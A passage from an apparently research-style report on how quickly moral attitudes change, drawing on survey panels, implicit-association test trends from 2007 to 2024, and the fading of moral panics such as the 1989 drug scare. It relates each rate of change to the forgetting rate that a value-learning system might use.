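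"Settled" also describes opinions only over the four years of a panel. Fifty-eight items favored one account in one panel and the other account in another, which suggests that either conditions differed or the evidence was weak enough for a few respondents to tip the result. Vaisey and Kiley accept that people sometimes make lasting changes, but believe this happens only in rare circumstances, mostly involving major public events. If changes in someone's circle of friends had similar effects, these were too infrequent to detect on most questions.

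Kiley (2021) tried to count the people who change their minds for good in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, using a statistical model to sort respondents into those who stay on one side of an issue, those who waver, and those who switch once and keep the new view. Across 544 questions from ten panels, people who switched for good made up less than 5% of respondents on about half the questions and more than 10% on only 17% of the questions. On same-sex marriage, 51% stayed on one side, 44% wavered, and 5% switched for good.

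Even if all of that 5% had moved toward support, support would have risen by only 1.25 points a year over a four-year panel, less than the 2 points a year within generations. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that some of the rise came from people who wavered and gradually gave supportive answers more often. Kiley's model would not detect this shift because it holds the balance of their answers constant. A population's average can therefore change permanently without many people switching decisively from one view to another.

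### What longer panels add

Four years may be too short for judging whether adults change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six long-running panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and other parts of people's outlook. Lersch fitted a trend line for each person, with its own starting point and slope, rather than testing whether the latest answer predicts the next. A lasting change appears as a slope, even if the person's answers fluctuate from survey to survey.

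*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that the model with personal slopes fitted best for 297 measures and the settled model for 112, while the other 19 were inconclusive. Most attitudes therefore show lasting change if researchers follow people for long enough. But the changes were small, at about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. On a yes/no question that divides the public evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so this is a shift of 3.5 points in ten years, or 0.35 points a year.

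Edelmann and colleagues argue that the two sides mostly disagree about what to emphasize. They reanalyzed 609 items, including those from the GSS panels, and divided the variation in people's answers into three parts:

| Source of variation | Typical share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between people | 55–70% |
| Lasting change within people | 3–8% |
| Temporary fluctuation and measurement error | 22–37% |

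When the researchers left out each person's final interview, the share of lasting change usually fell, which supports Lersch's point that short panels miss some lasting change. Their method also detects only change along a straight line. If someone adopts a new view, holds it for ten years and then gives it up, much of that change falls in the last row of the table, although a learner would have good reason to follow it.

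Lersch attributes lasting change to the new roles and surroundings people encounter during their lives, but did not measure the effects of particular events. *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) measured the effects of six: marrying, having a first child, losing a spouse through separation or death, starting work, becoming unemployed and retiring. It used 40 political measures from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and compared the change in people who went through an event with the change over the same period in similar people who had not.

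The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 12, so some effects are probably real. The clearest ones came after people entered the labor market, when their attitudes to immigration moved by 0.08 to 0.10. Otherwise, these events explain little of the lasting change in political views. Keskintürk did not test whether they have larger effects on attitudes outside politics.

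### Two cases of changed minds

Same-sex marriage is the best-documented case of many adults changing a moral judgment within a few years. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, interviewed the same 1,378 Americans three times from November 2008 to February 2016. Support for full marriage rights rose by 13 points, or 1.8 points a year. Because no new people entered the group, cohort replacement cannot have contributed to the rise.

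Between interviews, 16% to 29% of the panel changed their answer. Most became more supportive, though some of them went only as far as accepting civil unions, and others became less supportive. The rise was similar across age groups, regions and levels of education. Support rose faster among Republicans than among Democrats, who had started from a higher level.

Lee and Mutz compared each person with the same person at an earlier date, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant. Support rose among people who learned that a friend or relative was gay, went to church less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education. Learning that a friend or relative was gay had the largest effect, raising the probability of supporting full marriage rights by more than 20 points. The cause could partly run the other way, since gay people may be more open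 with friends who already support them. Together, the measured causes account for 4 of the 13 points. The rest came from influences that reached people across the whole panel, which Lee and Mutz could not identify.

A single conversation can also change minds. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) reports a randomized experiment in South Florida in which 56 canvassers visited 501 voters at home. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers encouraged voters to take the perspective of transgender people. This reduced prejudice for at least three months. About one voter in ten shifted, according to PBS's *Brief, face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says* (2016). Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* describes the effect as larger than the change in Americans' attitudes toward gay and lesbian people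 between 1998 and 2012.

This shows that a changed answer can outlast the conversation that produced it, but not that the change lasts by the standard of the GSS panels, which reinterviewed people only after two years. If the effect had faded within a year, it would have appeared in those panels as a temporary departure or not at all. Three months is also a minimum, so we cannot calculate a half-life from it. The effect on a population depends on how many people canvassers can reach. If they spoke to 1% of adults and one in ten of those shifted, opinion would move by 0.1 percentage points.

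### One person's answers and the public's average

For a learner that models individuals, φ gives a rough forgetting rate. The weight of the older answer relative to the newer one is (1 − φ)/φ. The two answers are two years apart, so this ratio equals λ², where λ is the forgetting factor per year. At φ = 0.5, λ is 1, and the learner should forget nothing. At φ = 0.6, λ is about 0.82, and the half-life is 3.4 years. Most GSS items have a φ between 0.5 and 0.6. The calculation uses only two earlier answers per person, and the best weights for a longer history may decline at a different rate.

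Most individual fluctuations cancel out in a population average. Suppose that fluctuation makes up 30% of the variance, near the middle of the range that Edelmann and colleagues found, on a yes/no question that divides people evenly. The fluctuation in one person's answer then has a standard deviation of √(0.30 × 0.25) ≈ 0.27, or 27 points. In the average of 1,000 people, it is 27/√1,000, or about 0.9 points. A lasting trend of one point a year would be hidden by the fluctuations in a single person's answers but visible in the average within several years. However, averaging does not remove a swing caused by an event that pushes many people in the same direction.

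Generational replacement also causes errors for a learner that follows a fixed group of users, because it gets no data from people who come of age later. If 2% of the public is replaced each year (r = 0.02) and newcomers differ by 25 points from the people who die, the learner's estimate would fall another 0.5 points behind public opinion every year, even if it tracked its own users accurately. Forgetting old evidence would not help, because the learner's data never included the newcomers' views.

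A learner that knows people's ages can account for generational replacement without forgetting if it keeps a separate estimate for each birth cohort and updates the cohorts' sizes. Answers from 1972 about communist books in libraries would still have been accurate for the surviving cohorts 47 years later, and the learner would have needed new data only for people who had since come of age. But the same approach would have left estimates of each generation's support for same-sex marriage about 30 points too low after 15 years.

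## What implicit-attitude tests show from 2007 to 2024

NORC and Gallup ask their moral questions once a year at most, which is too rarely to time a swing that lasts a few months. Project Implicit's website collects tests every day, so researchers can calculate monthly averages. Their published forecasts of these averages matched later data well for 2017 to 2020. The forecasts for 2021 to 2024 did not, because bias rose on topics where the researchers had predicted it would fall or stay level.

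### From reaction times to monthly averages

In the race version of the IAT, people use two keys to sort faces and words. In one part, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share the other with bad words. In the other part, the pairings are swapped. The score, D, is the difference between a person's average reaction times in the two parts, divided by the standard deviation of that person's reaction times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the first part and 800 in the second, with a standard deviation of 250, gets a D of 100/250 = 0.4.

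D ranges from −2 to 2, and a positive score means faster sorting when White is paired with good. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, treat scores within 0.15 of zero as little or no bias. Of the 3.3 million Americans who took the race test between 2007 and 2020, 65% scored above that range and 19% within it. When asked directly, only 29% said they preferred White people, and 60% said they liked both groups equally.

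The direct question uses a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means no preference. Psychologists call these answers explicit attitudes and the D scores implicit attitudes. On both measures, "bias" means a preference for the group with higher social status, such as White, straight or young people.

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) extended both series to December 2024 and added 2.5 million respondents, for a total of 9.5 million. Because the site's visitors had become older and a smaller share were White, the researchers reweighted the data to give every year the same mix of gender, race, education, age and political views. For example, if liberals make up 49% of the target mix but 60% of one year's visitors, each liberal counts as 0.49/0.60 ≈ 0.82 of a person and everyone else as 0.51/0.40 ≈ 1.28. This procedure, called raking, adjusts for one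 trait after another until all five match.

The series is reweighted to match the average mix of the site's visitors over 18 years. Two thirds of those visitors were women, 81% had a college education and the average age was 30. The series therefore shows how attitudes changed among people like these, which may differ from the change in the general public.

The researchers then fitted an ARIMA model (short for autoregressive integrated moving average) to each monthly series. In plain terms, such a model separates four things:

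- Season: a pattern that recurs every year, such as higher bias in winter.
- Drift: a steady slope up or down.
- Carry-over: the tendency of a high month to follow another high month.
- Shocks: disturbances that hit in one month and may still have some effect in the next few.

If the level of a series wanders instead of returning to a fixed value, the model works with the changes from month to month. An automatic procedure decides how many terms of each kind the data require. The researchers can then remove the season and the noise to see the underlying trend, or run the model forward to get a forecast. Each forecast comes with one band that should contain 80% of future months and a wider one that should contain 95%. (Some ARIMA models make the same forecasts as a learner with a fixed forgetting factor.)

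### The decline up to 2020

Between 2007 and 2020, implicit bias fell by 65% for sexuality, 26% for race and 25% for skin tone, according to *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*. It barely changed for age, disability and body weight. Explicit bias fell on all six topics, with declines ranging from 22% for age to 98% for race.

Standard deviations are a fairer measure of speed than these percentages, which depend on where each attitude started. They also let us compare the tests with the surveys. Implicit race bias fell from 0.33 to 0.24 in 14 years. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the average moved by 0.20 standard deviations. On a yes/no question that divides the public evenly, that would be a shift of 0.7 percentage points a year.

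| Attitude | Fall, 2007–2020 | In standard deviations | Equivalent survey shift, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit, sexuality | 0.31 → 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.4 |
| Implicit, race | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Explicit, sexuality | 0.61 → 0.08 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Explicit, race | 0.31 → −0.04 | 0.34 | 1.2 |

Explicit race bias fell almost four times as fast as implicit race bias when measured in percentages, but only 1.7 times as fast in standard deviations. All four speeds are close to those of lasting trends in the GSS and in Gallup's question on interracial marriage. This is some evidence that about one point a year is a normal pace for durable change in the United States, and not just a feature of survey questions.

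The decline was also broad. Men and women, liberals and conservatives, and older and younger people all moved toward neutrality on race. Black participants, who on average slightly favored Black people, changed little. Younger generations moved faster than older ones, but attitudes also changed within generations, so cohort replacement cannot have been the only cause.

Body weight was the exception. An earlier installment of *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, which covered the years up to 2016, found implicit weight bias moving away from neutrality. But Project Implicit replaced the test's pictures of faces with silhouettes in April 2010, so the results from before then are harder to compare with the rest.

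### A swing of about one year in 2016

Around 2016, bias rose for about a year on race, disability and body weight before the earlier trends resumed. Charlesworth and colleagues link these rises, respectively, to racist rhetoric around the Republican National Convention, the public mocking of a disabled journalist, and fat-shaming remarks that spread online. Attitudes to sexuality and age showed no such rise.

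The match between topics and events is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an election year has events that could explain a swing for almost any social group, and it is easy to find one after seeing the data. But measuring the length of the swing doesn't require knowing its cause. Monthly data are clearly better for this than the GSS, which had rounds in 2016 and 2018 and could have missed the swing altogether.

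After a disturbance, bias can drop back to the old trend line, or it can start falling again at the old pace from a higher level, which would make part of the disturbance permanent. The forecasts based on data up to 2016 fitted the next four years well, which suggests that bias returned close to the old line. This is not conclusive, since a forecast that starts during a disturbance may already include some of its effect.

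### The reversal after 2020

Based on data up to 2020, bias was forecast to fall or stay about level on every attitude from 2021 to 2024. Instead, it rose on all of them. The largest miss was for implicit sexuality bias, which was forecast to fall by 44% but rose by 9%. The table gives the values at the start and end of the four years. Attitudes to transgender people have no forecast because that test only began in 2020.

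| Attitude | Implicit, forecast | Implicit, measured | Explicit, forecast | Explicit, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.10 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.12 (+9%) | 0.12 → −0.01 | 0.08 → 0.08 (+10%) |
| Race | 0.23 → 0.21 | 0.23 → 0.25 (+6%) | −0.04 → −0.12 | −0.04 → −0.01 (+79%) |
| Skin tone | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.28 (+13%) | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.04 → 0.09 (+108%) |
| Transgender | – | 0.12 → 0.13 (+13%) | – | 0.41 → 0.48 (+16%) |
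| Age | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.43 → 0.44 (+4%) | 0.35 → 0.33 | 0.35 → 0.36 (+3%) |
| Disability | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.52 (+5%) | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.32 (+9%) |
| Body weight | 0.46 → 0.46 | 0.46 → 0.48 (+4%) | 0.60 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.65 (+11%) |

The largest percentage changes were small in absolute terms. Explicit skin-tone bias more than doubled, but it started at only 0.04. Its rise of 0.05 is equivalent to 5 people in 100 moving one step along the seven-point scale. Explicit weight bias rose by more, 0.07, but because it started higher, this was an increase of only 11%. The 79% increase reported for explicit race bias was a move toward neutrality. In 2021 the average respondent very slightly favored Black people over White people, and by the end of 2024 that preference had almost disappeared. Charlesworth and colleagues count this as an increase in bias because it went against the earlier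 trend. The skin-tone figures may also be less reliable, because Project Implicit changed that test in 2023 and far fewer people took the old version afterwards.

Charlesworth and colleagues write that most of the trends left the forecasts' 80% band, but their monthly figures suggest a smaller failure. In 11 of the 12 series with forecasts, more than half of the months were inside the 80% band. The exception was implicit age bias, with a third. In every series, at least 90% of the months were inside the 95% band. For implicit sexuality bias, 63% of the months were inside the 80% band and 96% were inside the 95% band. Taken one at a time, then, most of the series did nothing very unlikely under the models.

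All 12 series ended above their forecasts. If they were independent and equally likely to miss in either direction, this would happen about once in 4,000 cases. They are not independent, since a change in who visits the website could affect all of them, but the shared direction of the misses is still stronger evidence than the size of any one miss.

The forecast bands suggest that a value learner should be cautious about trusting a model because of its good track record. The models had 14 years of monthly data and had passed one four-year test, but the 95% band still included both further decline and a reversal. Morehouse and Banaji wrote in 2024 that implicit race bias could reach neutrality as early as 2035 if trends continued. With the four new years of data included, the lower edge of the 95% band reaches neutrality around 2060, and the central forecast takes more than 200 years to reach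 it.

By the end of 2024, after four years, the reversal had undone only about 5% of the earlier fall in implicit sexuality bias, 10–15% of the fall in race bias and around 40% of the fall in skin-tone bias. But it had lasted much longer than the swing of 2016. If implicit race bias kept rising at its pace since 2021, it would take more than 20 years to return to its 2007 level, and a learner would have to wait a long time to find out whether it was heading there.

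### When the trends turned

The researchers dated the reversal with a program that splits a series into segments with different slopes and looks for the best number of segments. The last breakpoint fell between April and August 2020 for five of the six implicit attitudes with long records, and in December 2019 for the sixth, age. Explicit attitudes to race, skin tone, disability and body weight turned later, between April and December 2021. Implicit and explicit attitudes to sexuality turned within a month of each other.

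So far, the only evidence that implicit attitudes change direction a year before explicit ones is one exploratory analysis of one episode, and sexuality, the topic with the largest forecast error, did not fit the pattern. If the pattern proved reliable, a learner could use implicit attitudes as an early warning of changes in explicit ones.

The dates also coincide with the change in the website's visitors after the Black Lives Matter protests began in the spring of 2020. If racial bias dipped during the protests and then returned to its earlier level, the program could have placed a breakpoint at the bottom of the dip. Such a dip would not explain why attitudes to disability and body weight changed direction in the same months. Reweighting corrects for changes in visitors' age and politics, but not for changes in why they take the test. The researchers checked this as far as they could by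 analyzing first-time visitors separately, and by comparing people who came for school or work with those who had heard about the site from others. The trends ran in the same direction in each group.

### Who changed

Young people moved toward neutrality fastest before 2020 and away from it fastest afterwards. Implicit sexuality bias rose from 0.02 to 0.07 among people under 20, an increase of 242%, and from 0.26 to 0.27 among people over 40, so the young were still much less biased in 2024. The age gap in race bias had nearly closed by then, as bias rose from 0.23 to 0.26 in the younger group and fell from 0.28 to 0.27 in the older group.

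Some of the rise among people under 20 could come from cohort replacement rather than from young people changing their minds. This time, the newcomers would be more biased than the young people before them. Anyone who was 17 or older in early 2021 had left the under-20 group by the end of 2024, so the later teenagers were mostly different people. Charlesworth and colleagues got similar results when they grouped people by year of birth, but their youngest generation also takes in new teenagers every year. Any part of the rise that comes from replacement is unlikely to reverse soon.

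Political differences were even larger on some topics. On the explicit scale, conservatives' sexuality bias rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals, who already slightly favored gay people, moved further in that direction, from −0.38 to −0.45. The rise among conservatives was 0.23 standard deviations in four years, equivalent to about 2.9 survey points a year, which is faster than nearly all of Smith's linear trends. Some of this rise may reflect changes in who calls themselves conservative. On race, both groups moved in the same direction by similar amounts.

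The overall average for explicit sexuality bias rose by only 0.01, because the 0.29 rise among conservatives was nearly cancelled out by the 0.08 fall among liberals. Of the people who take the site's sexuality test, 54% are liberals and 19% are conservatives, and 0.19 × 0.29 − 0.54 × 0.08 ≈ 0.01. In a population with equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, and no change among moderates, the average would have risen by 0.07. A learner trained on a similar set of volunteers might therefore detect no change while the attitudes of a large part of the public changed quickly.

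### A test for the influence of a moral panic

Charlesworth and colleagues also tested whether a moral panic could explain the rise in anti-gay bias. In 2020 and 2021, Google searches about "sexual grooming" and claims that gay and lesbian adults were grooming children to become gay both increased sharply. Explicit sexuality bias tended to be higher in months with more searches, with a correlation of 0.33, but implicit bias showed no such link.

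A correlation within the same month does not show which change came first, so the researchers used Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. They tried lags of one to six months in both directions and found no consistent effect. In a similar test, they found no support for the idea that hostility to transgender people had spilled over into attitudes to gay people.

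This is evidence against the panic as the sole cause, as is the rise in bias on unrelated topics such as body weight. The panic could still have contributed. Searches measure salience, and people who look up a claim may reject it. Tests of this kind would also miss an effect that appeared within the same month or built up over several years. Charlesworth and colleagues favor a combination of causes, including the pandemic, economic insecurity, political polarization and hostile rhetoric from politicians and on social media. They acknowledge that they developed this explanation after seeing the results.

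### Stable averages from unstable scores

Experiments on individuals show much faster change than any of these trends, but it doesn't last. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested nine brief interventions on 6,321 participants, mostly students. In one, participants read a vivid story in which a White man assaults them and a Black man rescues them. In another, they practiced pairing Black faces with good words. All nine interventions lowered implicit race bias on a test taken immediately afterwards, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later.

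Morehouse and Banaji do not find this fading surprising, since the interventions took about five minutes and people had a lifetime of contrary experience. Lai and colleagues cite a review of 585 experiments on implicit associations, of which only 22 had followed participants beyond a single session. Nine of those 22 found lasting change. The canvassing experiment in Florida, which used conversations and a different measure of prejudice, also found effects that persisted for three months. Quick fading is therefore well established for the nine interventions Lai and colleagues tested, but not for every attempt to change people's attitudes.

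*Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* reanalyzed 4,842 of the participants and found that average bias on each campus was more stable than individual students' scores. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, report that individuals' first and second scores correlated at only 0.25, while the averages of the 18 campuses correlated at 0.72. The idea that each participant returned to a personal baseline is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

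Payne and colleagues call their explanation the bias of crowds. They think an implicit score mostly measures the associations that a person's surroundings have just brought to mind. Those associations change from hour to hour, but people on the same campus share many of the same surroundings, so the campus average stays stable. Payne and colleagues compare this to radioactive decay, where nobody can predict when a given atom will decay but the half-life of the element is known precisely.

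In *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, Connor and Evers offer a simpler account, in which each person has a fairly stable level of bias, the test measures it badly, and averaging cancels the errors. They point out that Project Implicit's scores are slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays, and that the weekday averages have a retest correlation of 0.95. Yet the day of the week explains only 0.01% of the differences between individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's earlier scores, so a very reliable average can reflect a very small effect.

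Both sides accept that the averages are accurate, and the sample size supports this. The race test had about 18,000 usable results a month, so the margin of error on a monthly average is roughly 1.96 × 0.44/√18,000 ≈ 0.006, about as much as implicit race bias fell in a year. A learner could detect that trend within a year or two, compared with about four years for a typical GSS trend.

They disagree about what would change the average. If Connor and Evers are right, the average should change only as fast as people change or new people replace them. If surroundings matter most, it could shift quickly whenever laws, media or political rhetoric change, and past speeds would be of little use for predicting future ones. The turn in 2020 fits the bias of crowds better, because steady trends on several topics reversed within a few months after years in one direction. But period effects on individuals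 could produce the same pattern, so the turn hardly settles the dispute.

### What the scores measure

Averaging millions of tests does not remove influences other than attitudes that push everyone's scores in the same direction. Caution may be one such influence. *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* used a model of reaction times and errors to separate how easily people reach an answer from how sure they want to be before pressing a key. Across 115,601 participants and 39 topics, caution explained more of the variation in D scores than ease did. People tend to be especially careful with pairings that feel wrong to them, which raises their scores. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, the researchers do not think this invalidates the test, but they want better ways to score it.

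A general change in how carefully people take online tests should shift bias scores on all topics together, so growing caution cannot explain why sexuality bias fell by 65% up to 2020 while age bias stayed level. It is a more plausible explanation for the years after 2020, when implicit bias rose on every topic at once. However, explicit bias, which is measured without reaction times, rose too.

Researchers also dispute whether the scores predict behavior. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) reports a study that supporters and critics of implicit measures designed together. The 2,114 White American participants shared money with Black and White partners and judged fictitious job applicants, among other tasks. A few days later they took four implicit tests and answered direct questions about race. The direct answers explained about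 45% of the variation in behavior, and the implicit tests added about 2.5%. On average, participants showed a pro-White bias on the implicit tests but slightly favored Black people in the tasks (Dolan, 2026, *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior*).

Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025) disputes even the 2.5%, objecting that the study fails to separate unconscious attitudes from preferences people could report themselves, or from quirks of the tests. Whether or not the objection holds, the explicit series is the better source for a learner meant to estimate what people value. The implicit series is more useful as a second record of when attitudes in a population began to change.

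Relatively few of the volunteers seek out the site on their own. Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair report in *International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* that 45% of visitors to the American site came for a school assignment and 18% for work. Only about a fifth came because of a news story, an internet search or a friend's recommendation. These figures weaken the objection that the data mainly describe people with a special interest in their own biases, but the volunteers are still not representative, since students and employees who receive such assignments differ from other Americans. Charlesworth and colleagues note that Gallup's representative polls also show a recent decline in acceptance.

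### Thirty-three other countries

Kurdi and colleagues tracked attitudes on sexuality, race, skin tone, age and body weight in 33 countries outside the United States from 2009 to 2019. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2025), explicit bias fell on all five topics, with the largest drop, 43%, on sexuality. Implicit bias fell by 36% on sexuality and stayed level on race, age and body weight. On skin tone, it fell and then rose, ending 20% higher.

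The decline in sexuality bias was widespread. Of the 28 countries with implicit scores for both 2009 and 2019, 25 showed a fall. In Germany the average fell from 0.41 to 0.18 standard deviations, and in Brazil from 0.58 to 0.15. In South Korea it rose from 0.37 to 0.58. Some of the smaller national samples are noisy, particularly in the early years, when the average country had only 535 sexuality tests a year. Growing samples can also make countries look more alike over time than they are. In simulations by Kurdi and colleagues, countries appeared to converge in 34% of runs when the samples grew as they had in reality, but in only 6% when all samples were the same size.

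On the other topics, international trends differ from American ones. Implicit race bias fell by a quarter in the United States during roughly the same period but stayed level in the 33 countries taken together. Implicit skin-tone bias was falling among Americans while it rose in 23 of the 29 countries with data for both years. A forgetting rate based on American implicit scores would therefore be a poor guide elsewhere. Even within one country, the direction of the trend can depend on the measure. In the United Kingdom, explicit skin-tone bias fell from 0.36 to 0.16 standard deviations while implicit bias rose from 0.57 to 0.75.

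## How quickly moral panics and fads fade

Few moral panics have been polled often enough to show how fast they fade. The American alarm about drugs in the late 1980s is an exception, because several organizations repeatedly asked people to name the country's most important problem while the alarm grew and subsided.

### The drug panic of 1989

Drugs were not among the problems Americans named most often in Gallup's polls between 1979 and 1984. Concern grew after crack, a smokable form of cocaine, began to spread in some cities in late 1985 and two well-known athletes died of cocaine overdoses in June 1986. By that August, 13% of respondents to a New York Times/CBS News poll named drugs as the top problem, according to *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 1994).

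The steepest rise came three years later. The Los Angeles Times' *4 of 10 in Poll Rate Drugs Worst Problem* reports that the share rose from 19% in January 1989 to 44% in August in Washington Post–ABC News polls. It reached 63% in a Times Mirror survey on September 7–10, archived by Pew Research Center, up 36 points from three months earlier. President George H. W. Bush had given a televised speech on drugs that week, and 39% of respondents had seen at least part of it. The New York Times and CBS News measured 64% that month and then tracked the decline.

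| New York Times/CBS News poll | Named drugs as the top problem | Half-life implied by the fall since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| September 1989 | 64% | – |
| November 1989 | 38% | 2.7 months |
| April 1990 | 30% | 14.7 months |
| July 1990 | 18% | 4.1 months |
| August 1990 | 10% | 1.2 months |

If the share decays exponentially toward zero, its half-life is the elapsed time multiplied by ln 2 and divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the first and last readings. For the whole period, this gives

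11 × 0.693 / ln(64/10) ≈ 4.1 months.

Reason's *Reality Check* puts the 10% reading a full year after the peak, which would make the half-life 4.5 months. Fitting a line to the logarithms of all five readings gives a half-life of 5.0 months.

However, the share fell unevenly, by 26 points in two months and then by only 8 in the next five. The fastest fall came in the summer of 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. Because only one problem can be the most important, a new crisis can reduce an old one's share even if nobody has become less worried about it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda attribute the decline mainly to competition from the recession and the Gulf crisis, and to the accompanying loss of media interest.

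The half-life also depends on the normal level of concern, which is above zero because some people name drugs even in quiet years. If the normal level was 5%, the excess fell from 59 points to 5, with a half-life of 3.1 months. If it was 8%, the excess fell from 56 points to 2, with a half-life of 2.3 months. With so little of the excess left, a sampling error of a few points in the last poll changes the result considerably. Reasonable estimates from these five polls therefore range from two to five months.

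A sparser series from the Bureau of Justice Statistics implies a half-life of about 20 months, four to five times as long. It lists one Gallup reading a year, from 27% in May 1989 through 18%, 11% and 8% to 6% in January 1993. Both sources have 18% for July 1990, but the list has no readings between May 1989 and July 1990, so it misses the peak. Its first reading dates from when concern was still rising, and most of the later ones cover the slow end of the decline. A learner with only one reading a year could likewise wrongly conclude that panics fade almost as slowly as ordinary opinion changes.

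The concern also returned in later Gallup readings. The share naming drugs went back up to 17% in January 1997, then fell to 5% by May 1999, so a single decay curve can describe at most one episode.

### Press coverage and the length of the alarm

Between 1985 and 1994, the share of people naming drugs as the country's most important problem ranged from under 5% to over 60%. Fan (1996), in *News media framing sets public opinion*, found that press reports describing drugs as a crisis could explain the changes in this share, while other press discussion of drugs contributed almost nothing. Public opinion also affected press coverage, but only weakly.

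A simple model shows how coverage could drive such a series. Let s be the share of people who name drugs and c the amount of crisis coverage. Each month, s changes by

a × c × (1 − s) − b × s

The first term represents people whom the coverage persuades, and a measures how persuasive it is. The second term represents people who move on to other problems at rate b. If coverage stopped, s would halve every 0.693/b months.

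In practice coverage fades gradually, which can hide how quickly people move on. Suppose people would lose interest with a half-life of one month without coverage, while the amount of coverage halves every four months. After an initial period, the share naming drugs would also halve about every four months, because the remaining coverage would keep persuading new people. The half-life measured in 1989–90 may therefore reflect how long journalists and politicians pursued the story more than how long a person stays alarmed. It would be a poor guide to a panic that the press dropped after a week or kept covering for years.

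The number of magazine articles alone does not explain the polls. Goode and Ben-Yehuda counted magazine articles on several drug topics and found 280 in 1986, 116 in 1987, 133 in 1988 and 222 in 1989. More articles appeared in 1986 than in 1989, yet the share of poll respondents naming drugs was about five times as high in September 1989 as in August 1986. Fan's distinction between crisis reports and other coverage could account for this, but so could television coverage, which the count leaves out, or the president's speech.

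Fan's result is a correlation over time, and real events can move press coverage and public opinion together. *Framing and the Public Agenda* (Jasperson, Shah and colleagues, 1998) extended a similar approach beyond drugs to the federal budget deficit, comparing polls from 1994 to 1996 with predictions made from media content, but the problem of shared causes remains. A learner that used both news articles and opinion polls could also count the same alarm twice, once in the coverage and again in the public's response.

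### What remains when attention has moved on

Carroll's *Public: Drugs a Serious Problem in the United States* (2003) reports that only 2% of Americans in an October 2003 Gallup poll named drugs as the country's top problem, but 71% still called the nation's drug problem extremely or very serious. Three years earlier, the figures were 5% and 83%.

That judgment softened slowly. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 83% of high school seniors worried often or sometimes about drug abuse in 1990, compared with 53% in 2003, an average drop of 2.3 points a year. The share naming drugs as the top problem had fallen about 25 times as fast, by 54 points in eleven months. Worry and perceived seriousness are not quite moral judgments. Support for legal marijuana is closer to one, and it fell and recovered over decades.

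The drug panic also led to a law that long outlasted it. In September 1986, the House of Representatives voted 393 to 16 for a package of tougher sentences and more spending on enforcement and treatment. President Reagan signed the final bill that October. It was the first major federal drug law in 15 years. When it passed, about one person in eight named drugs as the top problem in polls, and that share peaked three years later. The law set far heavier sentences for crack than for the same amount of powder cocaine. Congress did not narrow that gap until the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, twenty years after the public had turned to other problems. Garland also says the drug panic drove the growth of mass imprisonment in the United States.

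Some of what the government built in those years was temporary. The White House drug office went from 146 staff under Bush to 24 under Clinton in 1993. The long prison sentences may have lasted because a president can cut an office alone, while shortening sentences takes a vote in Congress and few politicians gain from proposing it. A learner that treated laws as evidence of what people currently value would pick up the alarm of 1986 for decades, however quickly it discounted old polls.

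### The ritual-abuse allegations

The drug polls fit the belief that panics are brief, but the American scare over satanic child abuse fits it much less well. In the 1980s, prosecutors, therapists and parents in several places came to believe that secret groups were ritually abusing children. The best-known case began in 1983 with accusations against staff at the McMartin preschool in California and ended in 1990 without a conviction. Goode and Ben-Yehuda still described the scare as current in 1994. By then it had also reached Britain, where Garland dates it to the early 1990s.

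The alarm lasted at least eleven years. If it had halved every five months, it would have shrunk to a thousandth of its original size in a little over four years. The claims appear to have been entirely unfounded, according to Garland, who noted in 2008 that some people were still in prison because of them.

Moral panics can still be called brief if we count the allegations as many short panics in different towns. Garland points out that panics over child abuse and drugs often form a series in which each episode builds on the last. But a learner would still receive repeated bursts of similar evidence over ten years, and each burst would weaken the case for treating the next as temporary.

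Another explanation is that the ritual-abuse scare never involved most of the public. Goode and Ben-Yehuda expect panics with little or no factual basis to alarm only a minority. That minority may stay alarmed longer because its concern doesn't depend on national headlines, where other problems compete for space. If so, the half-life from the drug polls applies to nationwide salience and not to the beliefs of committed groups. This would hardly affect a learner that estimates average national opinion, but one that learns from a particular profession or community could keep picking up a false belief for as long as that group held it.

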